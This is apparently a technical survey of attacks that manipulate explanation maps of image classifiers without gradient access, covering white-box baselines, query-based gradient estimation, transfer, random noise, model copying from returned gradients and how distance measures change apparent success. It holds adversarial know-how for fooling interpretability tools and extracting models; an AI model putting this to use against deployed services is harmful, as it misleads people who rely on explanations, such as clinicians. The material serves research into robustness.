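# Black-box attacks on explanation maps: can they be manipulated without access to gradients or architecture?

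## Explanation maps, attacks on them, and what the attacker can see

An explanation map, also called an attribution map or saliency map, is an array of scores for how much each pixel of an image or each word of a text mattered to a model's prediction. It is usually shown as a heatmap over a photograph. If a neural network labels the photograph "dog", for example, the warm colours might sit on the dog's head. Such maps exist because a deep network's output doesn't include reasons, and the person who receives it may need some. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who might use the map of a tissue image to decide where to take a biopsy.

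Ghorbani and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to an image can move the map to quite different parts of the picture without changing the label. They used the network's weights and gradients to find these changes. Outsiders seldom have either, so the finding's practical importance depends on whether an attacker can do the same without them.

(A warning about names: "saliency model" usually means a network that predicts where people will look in a picture. An attack on such a network changes a prediction, and evidence from it does not bear on explanation maps.)

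### How a map comes about

Write $S(x)$ for the score that the network gives to its predicted class on the input $x$, and $x_i$ for pixel $i$. The simplest explanation method, the gradient, takes the slope of the score at each pixel:

$$h_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A large value means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the score a lot. Some researchers keep the sign and drop the bars. Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the pixel's value, which in a linear model gives exactly the pixel's contribution to the score:

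$$h_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrated gradients average the slope along the straight line from a neutral baseline $\bar{x}$, often a black image, to the real image:

$$h_i(x) = (x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar{x}+t(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The averaging fixes a defect in the other two formulas. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a one-pixel network, $f(x) = 1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input both give the pixel a score of zero, although the pixel is the only reason the output is 1. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so integrated gradients multiply the input by an average slope of $\tfrac12$ and give a score of $2\times\tfrac12=1$.

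Four more methods recur in the experiments. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels. Grad-CAM uses the gradient flowing into the last convolutional layer to draw a coarse map of the regions that favoured the class. LIME queries the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a linear model to the model's outputs and uses the linear model's coefficients as scores. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and credit each feature with its average effect on the output when it is added to other features.

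These methods differ in what they need from the model. The methods above, up to and including Grad-CAM, pass a signal backwards through the network, so they need access to the network itself. LIME needs only inputs and outputs, and SHAP has versions of both kinds. *Gradient-free Post-hoc Explainability Using Distillation Aided Learnable Approach* (2024) makes the same distinction, and cites the growing number of large models that allow only queries as its reason for working on query-only methods.

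The person who attacks a map need not be the person who computes it. A hospital or company that owns a model can compute a gradient map and give it to a user who could not have computed it. But anyone who sees the model's scores can use LIME to compute a map close to the owner's, with some differences due to LIME's random sampling. Whether an attacker can see the map therefore depends on both the explanation method and what the service returns.

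### The attack as an optimisation problem

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of more than 50 papers, lists changes to the input, poisoned training data, fine-tuned models and hidden triggers as ways to make an explanation misleading. Only changes to the input are relevant here, because the other methods require some control over the model or its training.

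For such changes Ghorbani and colleagues wrote down the problem that most later work has kept. Find a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\quad \text{label}(x+\delta)=\text{label}(x)$$

where $D$ is some distance between two maps and $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$ means that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=8$, a common choice, that is about 3% of a 0-to-255 pixel scale. This is untargeted manipulation, which aims only at a different map. In targeted manipulation the attacker picks a map $h^t$ beforehand and minimises the distance between $h(x+\delta)$ and $h^t$.

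The condition on the prediction can be loose, requiring only that the top label stay the same, or strict, requiring that the scores of all classes stay nearly the same. The strict form makes the attack harder because it leaves fewer ways to change the input, but it also gives the victim less to notice.

### Four ways to measure how far a map moved

The choice of $D$ can decide whether an attack looks devastating or feeble. A map of 3 by 3 pixels is enough to show it. Let $A$ be the original map, with scores that add up to 100, and let $B$ and $C$ be two maps that might come out after a perturbation:

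$$A=\begin{pmatrix}30&20&5\\15&10&4\\8&6&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}30&10&8\\6&20&5\\15&4&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}21&20&3\\19&5&4\\2&8&18\end{pmatrix}$$

*Top-k intersection* is the share of the $k$ highest-scored pixels that stay among the top $k$. For $k=3$, the top pixels of $A$ have scores of 30, 20 and 15. Only the corner pixel stays in the top three in $B$, so the intersection is 1/3. All three stay in $C$, so the intersection is 1.

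*Rank correlation* (Spearman's) uses the order of all the pixels. Each pixel gets a rank from 1 to 9 in each map, and $d_i$ is the difference between its two ranks. The correlation is $1-6\sum d_i^2/(n(n^2-1))$ with $n=9$. The squared differences add up to 30 for $B$ and 48 for $C$, which gives 0.75 and 0.60. A value of 1 means the order is unchanged, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

*L1 change* is the sum of the absolute pixel differences divided by the total of the original map. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) reports its results as this ratio, in percent. Here it is 42% for $B$ and 44% for $C$.

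*Centre-of-mass shift* is the distance between two maps' balance points, with the scores treated as weights. Counting rows from the top and columns from the left, the balance point is (1.61, 1.58) for $A$, (1.73, 1.64) for $B$ and (1.84, 1.83) for $C$. The shift from $A$ is therefore 0.13 pixels for $B$ and 0.34 pixels for $C$.

| Distance from $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Top-3 intersection | 1/3 | 3/3 |
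| Rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| L1 change | 42% | 44% |
| Centre-of-mass shift | 0.13 | 0.34 |

By top-3 intersection, $B$ has changed drastically and $C$ has not changed at all. By the shift and the rank correlation, $C$ has changed more than $B$, and by L1 change the two are nearly equal. A viewer would probably first notice the bright new corner at the lower right of $C$. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the shift followed visible change best among the measures they tried.

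Two of these measures can mislead. The intersection expected by chance depends on the size of $k$ relative to the number of pixels. Two unrelated maps of nine pixels share one of their top three on average, so $B$ is exactly at chance, whereas two unrelated maps of 224 by 224 pixels would share only about 2% of their top 1,000. L1 change is sensitive to scale. If a perturbation doubled every score without changing the pattern, the L1 change without normalisation would be 100%, while the other three measures would show no change. Ghorbani and colleagues avoid this by first dividing each map by its sum.

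### The white-box attacks

The attack by Ghorbani and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2017 and at the AAAI conference in 2019, is the reference point for untargeted attacks. It is a white-box attack, so it uses the target's weights and gradients. It starts from the original image. In each of 300 rounds, it computes how $D$ would respond to each pixel, moves every pixel by 0.5 in the direction that increases $D$, and limits each pixel's total change to $\epsilon$. It then returns the image with the largest $D$ among those that kept their label.

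They ran it with different choices of $D$. One version lowers the scores of the $k$ pixels that originally mattered most, and another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible. The tests used a small network called SqueezeNet and 512 correctly classified pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Both versions changed the maps far more than random-sign noise of the same size, although the noise also changed them considerably. Integrated gradients maps were harder to change than gradient or DeepLIFT maps. The predicted labels stayed the same throughout, and the confidence of the predictions barely changed.

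A further version is partly targeted, because it raises the scores inside a region that the attacker chooses. In the main example, the map for a picture of a trailer truck moves to a cloud above the truck. Ghorbani and colleagues give only examples as evidence for this version, since each picture needs its own region and they could not average over pictures.

Full targeted manipulation came with Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. They took the map of one image, say a cat, and perturbed another image, say a dog, until the dog's map looked like the cat's. With $g$ for the vector of all class outputs, the attack minimises

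$$\|h(x+\delta)-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|^2$$

by gradient descent. The first term pulls the map towards the chosen one, the second holds the outputs in place (the strict form of the condition), and $\gamma$ sets the balance. They tried 100 images for each of six explanation methods on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. Among the six were guided backpropagation, a gradient that drops negative values on the way back, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backwards layer by layer. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, every label survived, and the median change in the output vector was of the order of 0.001.

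Dombrowski and colleagues had comparable success on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121. They attacked each network separately, using its own gradients, so the result shows that several architectures share the weakness. It doesn't show whether a perturbation made for one network would work on another.

Both attacks depend on model access more deeply than the word "gradient" suggests. A gradient map is already a first derivative of the network, so to improve the map step by step one needs the second derivative. Most image networks use ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$ and consist of two straight pieces, and their second derivative is zero almost everywhere. The optimiser then has no direction to follow. Both groups got round this by replacing each ReLU during the search with a smooth approximation,

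$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

which comes closer to ReLU as $\beta$ grows, and then testing the finished image on the original network. Someone who can only send images to a service cannot swap out its units. An attacker without access has to find a substitute for this step, and the attempts to do so differ mainly in what the attacker gets to see.

### Four levels of access

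With *weights and gradients*, the attacker can do all of the above.

With *returned scores and maps*, the attacker sends an image and receives the class scores and the explanation map. The attacker isn't told which way to change a pixel, but can see whether each trial image changed the map. This is the setting of AttaXAI, the query attack that Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) present in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, and of eXIAA, the one-step attack of Pesce and colleagues.

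With *returned scores only*, the attacker has to guess what the map looks like or rebuild it. Rebuilding a LIME map is feasible, as noted above. To estimate a gradient map, the attacker can change one input value slightly, query again and divide the change in score by the change in input. This takes a query for every input value, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. None of the map attacks named so far works under this restriction, though attacks on predictions routinely do. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review of 164 attacks on image classifiers, divides the setting further by whether the service returns all the scores, the top few or only a label.

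The attacker with the least access has *only a substitute model or random noise*. An attacker with a substitute model can run a full white-box attack on it and submit the result unchanged to the hidden target, which is called a transfer attack. Random noise requires no model. Papers usually include it as a control, such as the random signs in Ghorbani and colleagues and the Gaussian noise in Pesce and colleagues, but noise that changes a map without changing the label is itself an attack that anyone could carry out.

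| What the attacker has | What it reveals about the target's map | Where the experiments are |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | The map and how each pixel affects it | Ghorbani and colleagues; Dombrowski and colleagues |
| Returned scores and maps | The map of every image sent | AttaXAI; eXIAA |
| Returned scores only | A rebuilt map, at the price of many queries | Mostly attacks on predictions |
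| A substitute model or plain noise | Nothing directly | Transfer attacks; noise controls |

Researchers use "black-box" for everything below the first row. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues define it as covering attacks that use a different model, the target's raw outputs, or no model at all. Pesce and colleagues apply it to an attacker who receives explanations. *Contract And Conquer* (2026), which is about attacks on predictions, uses the term for score-based, label-based and transfer-based attacks.

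The sharpest complaint about this habit comes from the neighbouring field of privacy. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in another review titled *SoK*, examine 25 studies that use explanations to copy models or extract private data, and find "black-box" attached to anything from a service that returns a label to one that returns the full input gradient. They propose to state separately what the attacker knows about the model and what the interface gives away. The gap between the two can be wide. In an experiment by Milli and others from 2019 that they cite, a copy of a convolutional network for handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, where queries that returned labels had to number 1,000. A service that answers with raw gradient maps may thus give away much of what hiding the weights was meant to protect. (The maps in attack experiments are often less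 generous, because taking absolute values, or adding up the colour channels, discards part of the gradient.)

An attack that succeeds when the attacker receives explanation maps is therefore little evidence that an attacker who never sees one would succeed. Failures also need careful interpretation, because attackers with more information do not always have better attacks. When Suya and colleagues compared attacks on predictions, their own improved method, which used the top class's confidence score, did worse in most comparisons than an existing method that used only the label, because nobody had yet found a good way to use the extra information.

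## What theory predicts for random, query-based and transferred perturbations

Someone who cannot see a network's gradients can add random noise to an image, search for a perturbation by sending queries, or try a perturbation that works on another network. How well each method works depends on how quickly the direction of the target network's gradient changes with the input. The calculations below use the signed gradient map because it is the simplest case.

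### Noise against the worst perturbation

Write $h(x)=\nabla S(x)$ for this map and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the score, $H_{ij}=\partial^2 S/\partial x_i\partial x_j$. Each entry gives the change in the slope at pixel $i$ when pixel $j$ changes. For a small perturbation,

$$h(x+\delta)-h(x)\approx H\delta$$

A linear model has $H=0$ and the same map for every input, so nothing can move its map.

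$H$ is symmetric, so there are $d$ perpendicular directions (one for each input value) along which it simply multiplies by a number, the curvature in that direction. The worst perturbation of length $r$ points along the direction of largest curvature and changes the map by $r\|H\|_{op}$, where $\|H\|_{op}$ is the size of that curvature. Random sign noise, $\delta_i=\pm\epsilon$, has length $r=\epsilon\sqrt d$ and favours no direction. When one averages over the signs, the cross terms cancel and leave

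$$\mathbb{E}\|H\delta\|^2=\epsilon^2\|H\|_F^2=\frac{r^2}{d}\|H\|_F^2$$

where $\|H\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, use the same identity with Gaussian vectors to estimate $\|H\|_F$ cheaply during training. Dividing the typical effect of noise by the worst case gives

$$\frac{\text{noise}}{\text{worst case}}\approx\frac{\|H\|_F}{\sqrt d\,\|H\|_{op}}$$

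If $k$ directions have equal curvature and the rest have none, this ratio is $\sqrt{k/d}$. For a 224 by 224 colour image ($d=150{,}528$) with a single curved direction, noise has 1/388 of the effect of the worst perturbation. With 1% of the directions curved it has a tenth, and with a quarter of them, half. Noise comes close to a real attack only when the curvature is spread over a large share of all directions. (Attacks usually limit the change per pixel instead of the length. That can only weaken the worst case, so noise may do somewhat better than the ratio suggests.)

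Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a similar result for predictions in *Robustness of classifiers*. If the boundary between the classes isn't too curved, random noise must be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes the label before it does the same. Only one direction leads straight across a nearly flat boundary, so noise needs the full factor of $\sqrt d$. A map can change along many directions at once, so noise too small to change the label may still alter the map, which is what an attacker needs.

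### Why the maps of ReLU networks move at all

For ReLU networks, where $H$ is zero almost everywhere, the formula predicts no change. But such a network is linear only within separate regions of the input space. Its map stays constant within a region and jumps when the input crosses into the next one. Dombrowski and colleagues illustrate this in their 2020 paper with two inputs and two units:

$$g(x)=\max(0,\,w_1\cdot x)+\max(0,\,w_2\cdot x),\qquad w_1=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1),\quad w_2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1)$$

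Where only the second unit is active, the map is $w_2$. If the input moves from there along a path that keeps the network's output $g$ constant, it enters a region where both units are active and the map is $w_1+w_2=(\sqrt2,0)$, and then one where only the first is active and the map is $w_1$. Along this path, the score of the second pixel goes from $-0.71$ through 0 to $0.71$. A map of absolute values would look the same at both ends, so an attacker would have to stop halfway, where both units are active, to change it.

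A perturbation of ordinary size can cross many boundaries in a deep network, and the jumps at those boundaries add up. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) treat the kinks as points of infinite curvature and show that how much the normalised gradient changes along a surface of constant score depends on how sharply that surface bends. The same argument yields the limits from smoothing discussed in a later section. For a ReLU network, then, the $H$ in the ratio above is best understood as the second derivative of a slightly smoothed version of the network.

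### One unit is too few, two are enough

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the role of dimension with a single unit, $S=g(w\cdot x)$. Its gradient is $g'(w\cdot x)\,w$, and to first order a perturbation changes the score of every pixel by the same relative amount:

$$\frac{(w\cdot\delta)\;g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}$$

For $\delta=\epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, this is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. When the length of $w$ is fixed, that sum grows with the dimension, and Ghorbani and colleagues give this growth as one reason the maps of large images are fragile.

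The model doesn't support that conclusion. If every score changes by the same factor, dividing the map by its sum, as Ghorbani and colleagues do, cancels the change. The perturbation is also the one that changes the score fastest, so an attacker would risk changing the label without altering the normalised map. Ghorbani and colleagues recognise this second problem. In an appendix, they show that the directions that change the map and the score fastest generally differ in a two-layer network. They also measure the angle between these directions on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and conclude that the fragility of the map can be orthogonal to that of the prediction.

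A second unit is enough to repair the example. Let

$$S(x)=\text{softplus}(u\cdot x)+\text{softplus}(v\cdot x),\qquad \text{softplus}(z)=\ln(1+e^z)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 whose entries all have the same size, $1/\sqrt d$. The gradient map is a weighted sum of the two vectors,

$$h(x)=\frac{u}{1+e^{-u\cdot x}}+\frac{v}{1+e^{-v\cdot x}}$$

Take $d=150{,}528$, $\epsilon=8/255$ and an input with $u\cdot x=v\cdot x=0$. Both weights are then 0.5 and the score is $2\ln2$.

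The attacker wants to switch off $u$ without changing the score. If $\text{softplus}(u\cdot x)$ falls to about 0, $\text{softplus}(v\cdot x)$ must rise to $2\ln 2=\ln 4$, which happens at $v\cdot x=\ln 3\approx1.1$. Since $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, their signs agree on half of the input values and differ on the other half. The attacker moves every value against the sign of $u$, by the full 8 steps (of 255) that the pixel limit allows where the signs differ and by about 6.6 steps where they agree. These small changes add up to $u\cdot x\approx-11$ and $v\cdot x\approx\ln3$, so the weight on $u$ falls from 0.5 to about 0 and the weight on $v$ rises from 0.5 to about 0.75.

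Before the attack, a map of absolute values is nonzero only on the half of the input where $u$ and $v$ agree, because the two vectors cancel on the other half. After the attack, all input values have equal scores, so half of the map's total has moved to places that had none, at the same score.

Random sign noise of the same size barely changes the map here. The sum $u\cdot\delta$ has a standard deviation of $\epsilon\approx0.03$ because its positive and negative terms nearly cancel, and each weight typically moves by less than 0.01. About 1% of the map's total moves elsewhere. For two equally curved directions, the ratio formula predicts that noise has 1/274 of the worst-case effect. The actual ratio in this example is about 1/50, because the first-order formula doesn't include the limit that weights can't fall below 0.

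Trained image networks are probably less extreme. In experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, sign noise alone changed the maps considerably, which suggests that the networks' curvature is spread over far more than two directions.

### Finding the direction by queries

An attacker who can send queries doesn't have to rely on luck. Let $F$ be whatever the attacker wants to increase, for example the distance between the original map and the map of a trial image. Each query gives one value of $F$ and no direction. To get a direction, the attacker adds Gaussian noise $z_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input, $n$ times over, and weights each noise vector by the value it produced:

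$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n F(x+z_i)\,z_i$$

The sum gives more weight to noise vectors that raise $F$ than to those that lower it, so it tends to point in a direction that increases $F$. In *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) use this estimator with the class score as $F$ to explain models that can only be queried. They prove that, under a mild condition on how fast $F$ grows, the estimator's average equals the gradient of $F$ averaged over the noise.

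With ReLU networks, that averaging can stand in for the softplus replacement used in white-box attacks, so being unable to swap out the target's units is a smaller handicap than it looks. A query attacker whose noise is large enough to cross region boundaries observes the jumps directly. Dombrowski and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for a one-layer network, averaging the ReLU gradient over suitable noise gives exactly the gradient of a softplus network.

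The real handicap is the number of queries. Suppose that $F$ is linear near the input, with true gradient $a$, and that the attacker subtracts $F(x)$ from every value first, which leaves the average unchanged and reduces the scatter. The expected squared error of the estimate is then

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g-a\|^2=\frac{d+1}{n}\,\|a\|^2$$

Every noise vector changes all $d$ input values at once, so the effect of the other $d-1$ values interferes with estimating the effect of any single value. Reducing the error to the length of the gradient takes about $d$ queries. With $n$ queries, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction is roughly $\sqrt{n/(n+d)}$. For 5,000 queries, that is 0.93 for a 28 by 28 grey image but only 0.18 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

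With an alignment of 0.18, a small step in the estimated direction still gains 18% of what the best step would, about 70 times as much as a step in a typical random direction. But the attacker has to make another 5,000 queries for each new step.

An attacker can save queries by searching over fewer parameters, such as the amounts in which to mix $m$ fixed patterns. The number of queries then grows with $m$ instead of $d$, but the best perturbation within reach is weaker. If the patterns are random and the map is curved in only one direction, the best mixture has $\sqrt{m/d}$ of the worst-case effect. Fawzi and colleagues found the same factor for labels, where a search through a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation about ten times as long as the shortest one. Patterns that suit the network, such as patches of neighbouring pixels, might do better than random ones, but any query-based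 search, including AttaXAI's, has to trade the number of queries against the strength of the perturbation it can find.

Zhang and colleagues try to save queries another way, by adding noise to one random rectangle of the image at a time. They prove that this lowers the variance at every pixel when the number of noise samples per pixel is held fixed. But smaller rectangles need more queries to cover the image, so the proof doesn't show that the method uses fewer queries in total.

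### What a returned gradient map gives away

An attacker needs fewer queries when a service returns signed gradient maps, because each answer contains $d$ numbers instead of one. For a linear model $S=w\cdot x$, the map is $w$, so one query reveals all the weights. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018), the source of the 10-query copy mentioned earlier, extends this to ReLU networks with one hidden layer of $q$ units.

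Their method uses the regions described above. The map is constant within a region, and crossing one boundary changes it by exactly one unit's weight vector, up to sign. For each unit, a binary search along a random line finds two inputs on either side of its boundary, and solving a set of linear equations then gives the signs. This takes on the order of $q\log q$ queries, regardless of image size. With access only to scores, the same procedure takes on the order of $dq\log q$ queries. The proof requires the units' weight vectors to be linearly independent and doesn't cover deeper networks.

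Milli and colleagues trained a copy of the model to match the returned gradients as well as the predictions. On CIFAR-10, copying a small convolutional network took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 with predictions only. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries by only a factor of ten. Returning SmoothGrad explanations, which average the gradients over noisy copies of the input, gave almost no protection against copying.

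To attack a map, one doesn't even need a copy. Take half the squared distance between the two maps as the quantity to increase, and write $w=h(x+\delta)-h(x)$ for their difference. Because $H$ is symmetric, the direction of steepest increase is $H$, taken at $x+\delta$, times $w$. That product is the rate at which the map changes along $w$, and one further query measures it:

$$Hw\approx\frac{h(x+\delta+sw)-h(x+\delta)}{s}$$

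for a small step $s$. Two returned maps per step thus do what would take on the order of $d$ queries if the attacker used only the distance. The map also shows which directions leave the score alone, namely those perpendicular to it. With $h^t$ in place of $h(x)$, the same calculation serves a targeted attack.

All this requires raw, signed gradients at good numerical precision. In a ReLU network, $s$ must also be large enough to cross boundaries. An attacker who sees only absolute values, a coloured heatmap, or a LIME or Grad-CAM map can only use the slower search from distances.

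### Gradient-like maps from scores alone

An attacker who can't see the explanation map can still learn something about the gradient from the model's scores. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2024) presents GEEX, a method that imitates integrated gradients using only these scores. It picks random points on the line from a baseline to the image, adds noise at each point, and combines the returned scores with the noise vectors as in the estimator above.

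Cai and Wunder tested the maps by deleting pixels in order of their scores and measuring the average fall in the model's confidence over the deletions. With 5,000 queries per image and deleted pixels set to the baseline, GEEX scored slightly higher than true integrated gradients on the 28 by 28 handwritten digits of MNIST (0.947 against 0.943). On ImageNet, with 299 by 299 colour images, it scored lower than integrated gradients (0.795 against 0.881) but higher than LIME (0.693). Cai and Wunder attribute the lower score to the variance of the estimator, which grows with the number of inputs. The gap narrowed as they allowed more queries.

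These figures are only somewhat encouraging for an attacker. The deletion test measures whether a map finds pixels that matter, and two maps can both do that while differing pixel by pixel. An attack also needs to know how the map changes. That requires subtracting one noisy estimate from another, and over a small step the noise can be larger than the difference. The attack by Ghorbani and colleagues runs for 300 rounds, so at 5,000 queries per map, just estimating the map once per round would take 1.5 million queries for one image.

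### Should a perturbation transfer?

With a substitute model, the attacker can compute derivatives without querying the target. Theory is less able to predict whether the resulting perturbation will work on the hidden target.

Transfer is plausible because networks trained on similar images for the same task may come to rely on similar features. If two networks contained the units $u$ and $v$ of the example above, a perturbation that switches off $u$ in one would switch it off in the other. Even a loose match can make transfer more effective than noise. Suppose the target's map is curved in one direction and the substitute's worst perturbation has a cosine of only 0.1 with that direction. To first order, the perturbation has a tenth of the worst-case effect on the target, which is still about 39 times the effect of noise. This advantage shrinks when the curvature is spread over many directions,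 because noise is then effective by itself. Without a noise control, a transfer experiment therefore gives little evidence of what the substitute contributed.

A perturbation that changes one model's explanation map may not transfer to another model, because the map consists of derivatives, and two functions can agree on the data but have different derivatives. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) makes this precise. Natural images fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A function defined on such a surface can be extended to the whole space with any choice of derivatives perpendicular to the surface. Two models can thus give the same score to every natural image and still produce different gradient maps.

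Even equal maps on the data would not be enough. Suppose that all natural inputs have $x_2=0$, and compare

$$f(x)=x_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde f(x)=x_1+5x_2^2$$

On the data, the two functions have the same scores and the same gradient, $(1,0)$. Changing $x_2$ by 0.1 changes the gradient of $\tilde f$ to $(1,1)$ and its score by 0.05, while the gradient of $f$ stays at $(1,0)$. An attack built on $\tilde f$ would fail completely on $f$.

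Such examples prove that transfer can fail but don't show how often. Although the theorem allows the derivatives to differ by any amount, the paper applies it to models deliberately trained to mislead. Two networks trained normally on the same images may be much more alike. The success of transferred attacks on predictions doesn't show that attacks on maps will transfer too, since the direction that changes a map fastest generally differs from the one that changes the score fastest.

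The copies that Milli and colleagues trained hint that architecture matters. Access to gradients cut the number of queries about tenfold when a VGG11 network imitated a hidden ResNet-18, but helped very little when a ResNet-18 imitated a hidden VGG11. However, they judged the copies by accuracy, and an accurate copy's explanation map may not change as the target's does.

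## Experiments with random noise

In 2017, Ghorbani and colleagues tested random noise on SqueezeNet with the same 512 photographs as their white-box attacks. They randomly raised or lowered each pixel's value by a fixed amount. With a change of 8 steps on the 255-step scale, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. This held for gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT maps.

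Random noise displaced 70% of the most important pixels, but the white-box attacks were far more effective. The original and noisy maps still shared 30% of these pixels, whereas two unrelated maps would share only about 2% by chance. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues report that noise did not substantially change the global shape of the maps, although local pockets were sensitive.

### What a shift of one pixel does to the measures

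A map can keep its shape while losing most of its top pixels because top-k intersection ignores distance. A bright pixel that moves by one position counts as lost, as if it had moved across the picture.

Suppose a row of 60 pixels has a score of 30 at every third pixel from 2 to 29 and 0 elsewhere. The left half contains ten bright pixels. If the whole map moves one pixel to the right, the bright pixels are 3, 6 and so on up to 30. No pixel is bright in both maps, so the top-10 intersection is 0. It would also be 0 if the bright pixels had moved to the right half of the row, to 32, 35 and so on up to 59.

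Blurring, which replaces each score with the average of itself and its two neighbours, separates the two cases. The original map becomes an even band with a score of 10 on pixels 1 to 30, and the shifted map becomes the same band on pixels 2 to 31. The blurred maps differ only at pixels 1 and 31, by 10 each, while the scores in each map total 300.

| Bright pixels after the perturbation | Top-10 intersection | L1 change | L1 change after blurring |
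|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, ..., 30 | 0 | 200% | 7% |
| 32, 35, ..., 59 | 0 | 200% | 200% |

The centre of mass moves by 1 pixel in the first row of the table and by 30 in the second, which may be why Ghorbani and colleagues found that this measure tracked visible change best. Gradient maps often resemble the first row, with isolated bright pixels scattered over an object, so a little noise can rearrange those pixels while the object stays highlighted.

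### Measures that forgive a small shift

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, a paper that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2024, argue that the common measures make random noise look like a strong attack. They propose to count a top pixel as preserved if it has a counterpart nearby. Let $S_k$ be the set of top $k$ pixels before the perturbation, $T_k$ the set after it, and $N_w(\cdot)$ the set of all pixels within $w$ places of a given set, diagonals included. Their two locality-sensitive measures, which they call LENS, are

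$$\text{recall}=\frac{|T_k\cap N_w(S_k)|}{k},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|S_k\cap N_w(T_k)|}{k}$$

Recall is the share of new top pixels near an old one, and precision is the share of old top pixels near a new one. With $w=0$, both equal the top-k intersection. In the example above, with $w=1$, both are 1 for the one-pixel shift and 0 for the jump.

Another measure deals with maps whose top pixels cluster in one spot. For each map, it picks the highest-scored pixel, excludes the pixels around it, picks the highest of the rest, and repeats until it has $k$ spread-out pixels. It then compares these sets in the same way.

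Kamath and colleagues applied the measures to noise and to the two main attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues. The following figures are for integrated gradients on SqueezeNet with ImageNet images, using $k=1{,}000$ and $w=3$ (windows of 7 by 7 pixels).

| Perturbation | Top-k intersection | LENS recall | LENS recall, spread-out pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Top-k attack | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
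| Centre-of-mass attack | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

The first column roughly reproduces the 2017 result. In the second column, noise looks mild but the attacks still look severe. This gap between noise and attacks matters more than the absolute scores, because a wider window can only raise a score, whatever the perturbation.

Wide windows also raise the score expected by chance. If 1,000 pixels are scattered at random over a 227 by 227 picture, the 7 by 7 windows around them cover about 61% of it. Two unrelated maps like this would have a LENS recall of about 0.61, compared with a top-k intersection of 0.02. Real maps can score lower, as they do after the attacks, because their top pixels cluster and the windows overlap. The score of 0.85 under noise is clearly above this level. Forcing the pixels apart makes the windows overlap less and cover more, so the 0.73 that remains after a white-box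 attack may be no better than chance. The LENS measures without forced spreading are therefore good evidence that noise mostly causes local changes, but the last column makes nearly every map look robust.

An attack's apparent success can depend heavily on the measure. Kamath and colleagues show one flower photograph before and after the top-k attack. The top-k intersection is 0.14, but recall is 0.40 with windows of 5 by 5 pixels and 0.95 when the pixels are also spread out.

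They also claim that, under top-k intersection, noise can be as strong as the white-box attacks. Their results support this only in some cases. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pictures of clothing, noise left 54% of the top 100 pixels in place, compared with 56% for the centre-of-mass attack and 38% for the top-k attack. On 128 by 128 photographs of flowers, noise left 82% of the top 1,000 pixels in place, compared with 42% and 18% for the same two attacks. The clothing pictures also received larger perturbations, up to 10% of the brightness range compared with 3% for the flowers.

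The more interesting test for an attacker without access adds a single random pattern to every image, as a universal perturbation that needs no model. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, with changes of 30% of the brightness range, this pattern left 59% of the top 100 pixels in place, compared with 75% for fresh noise on each image. On the flowers, the fixed pattern left 93% in place and fresh noise left 82%. A fixed pattern can thus disturb many maps at once, but the results don't show that it does so better than fresh noise.

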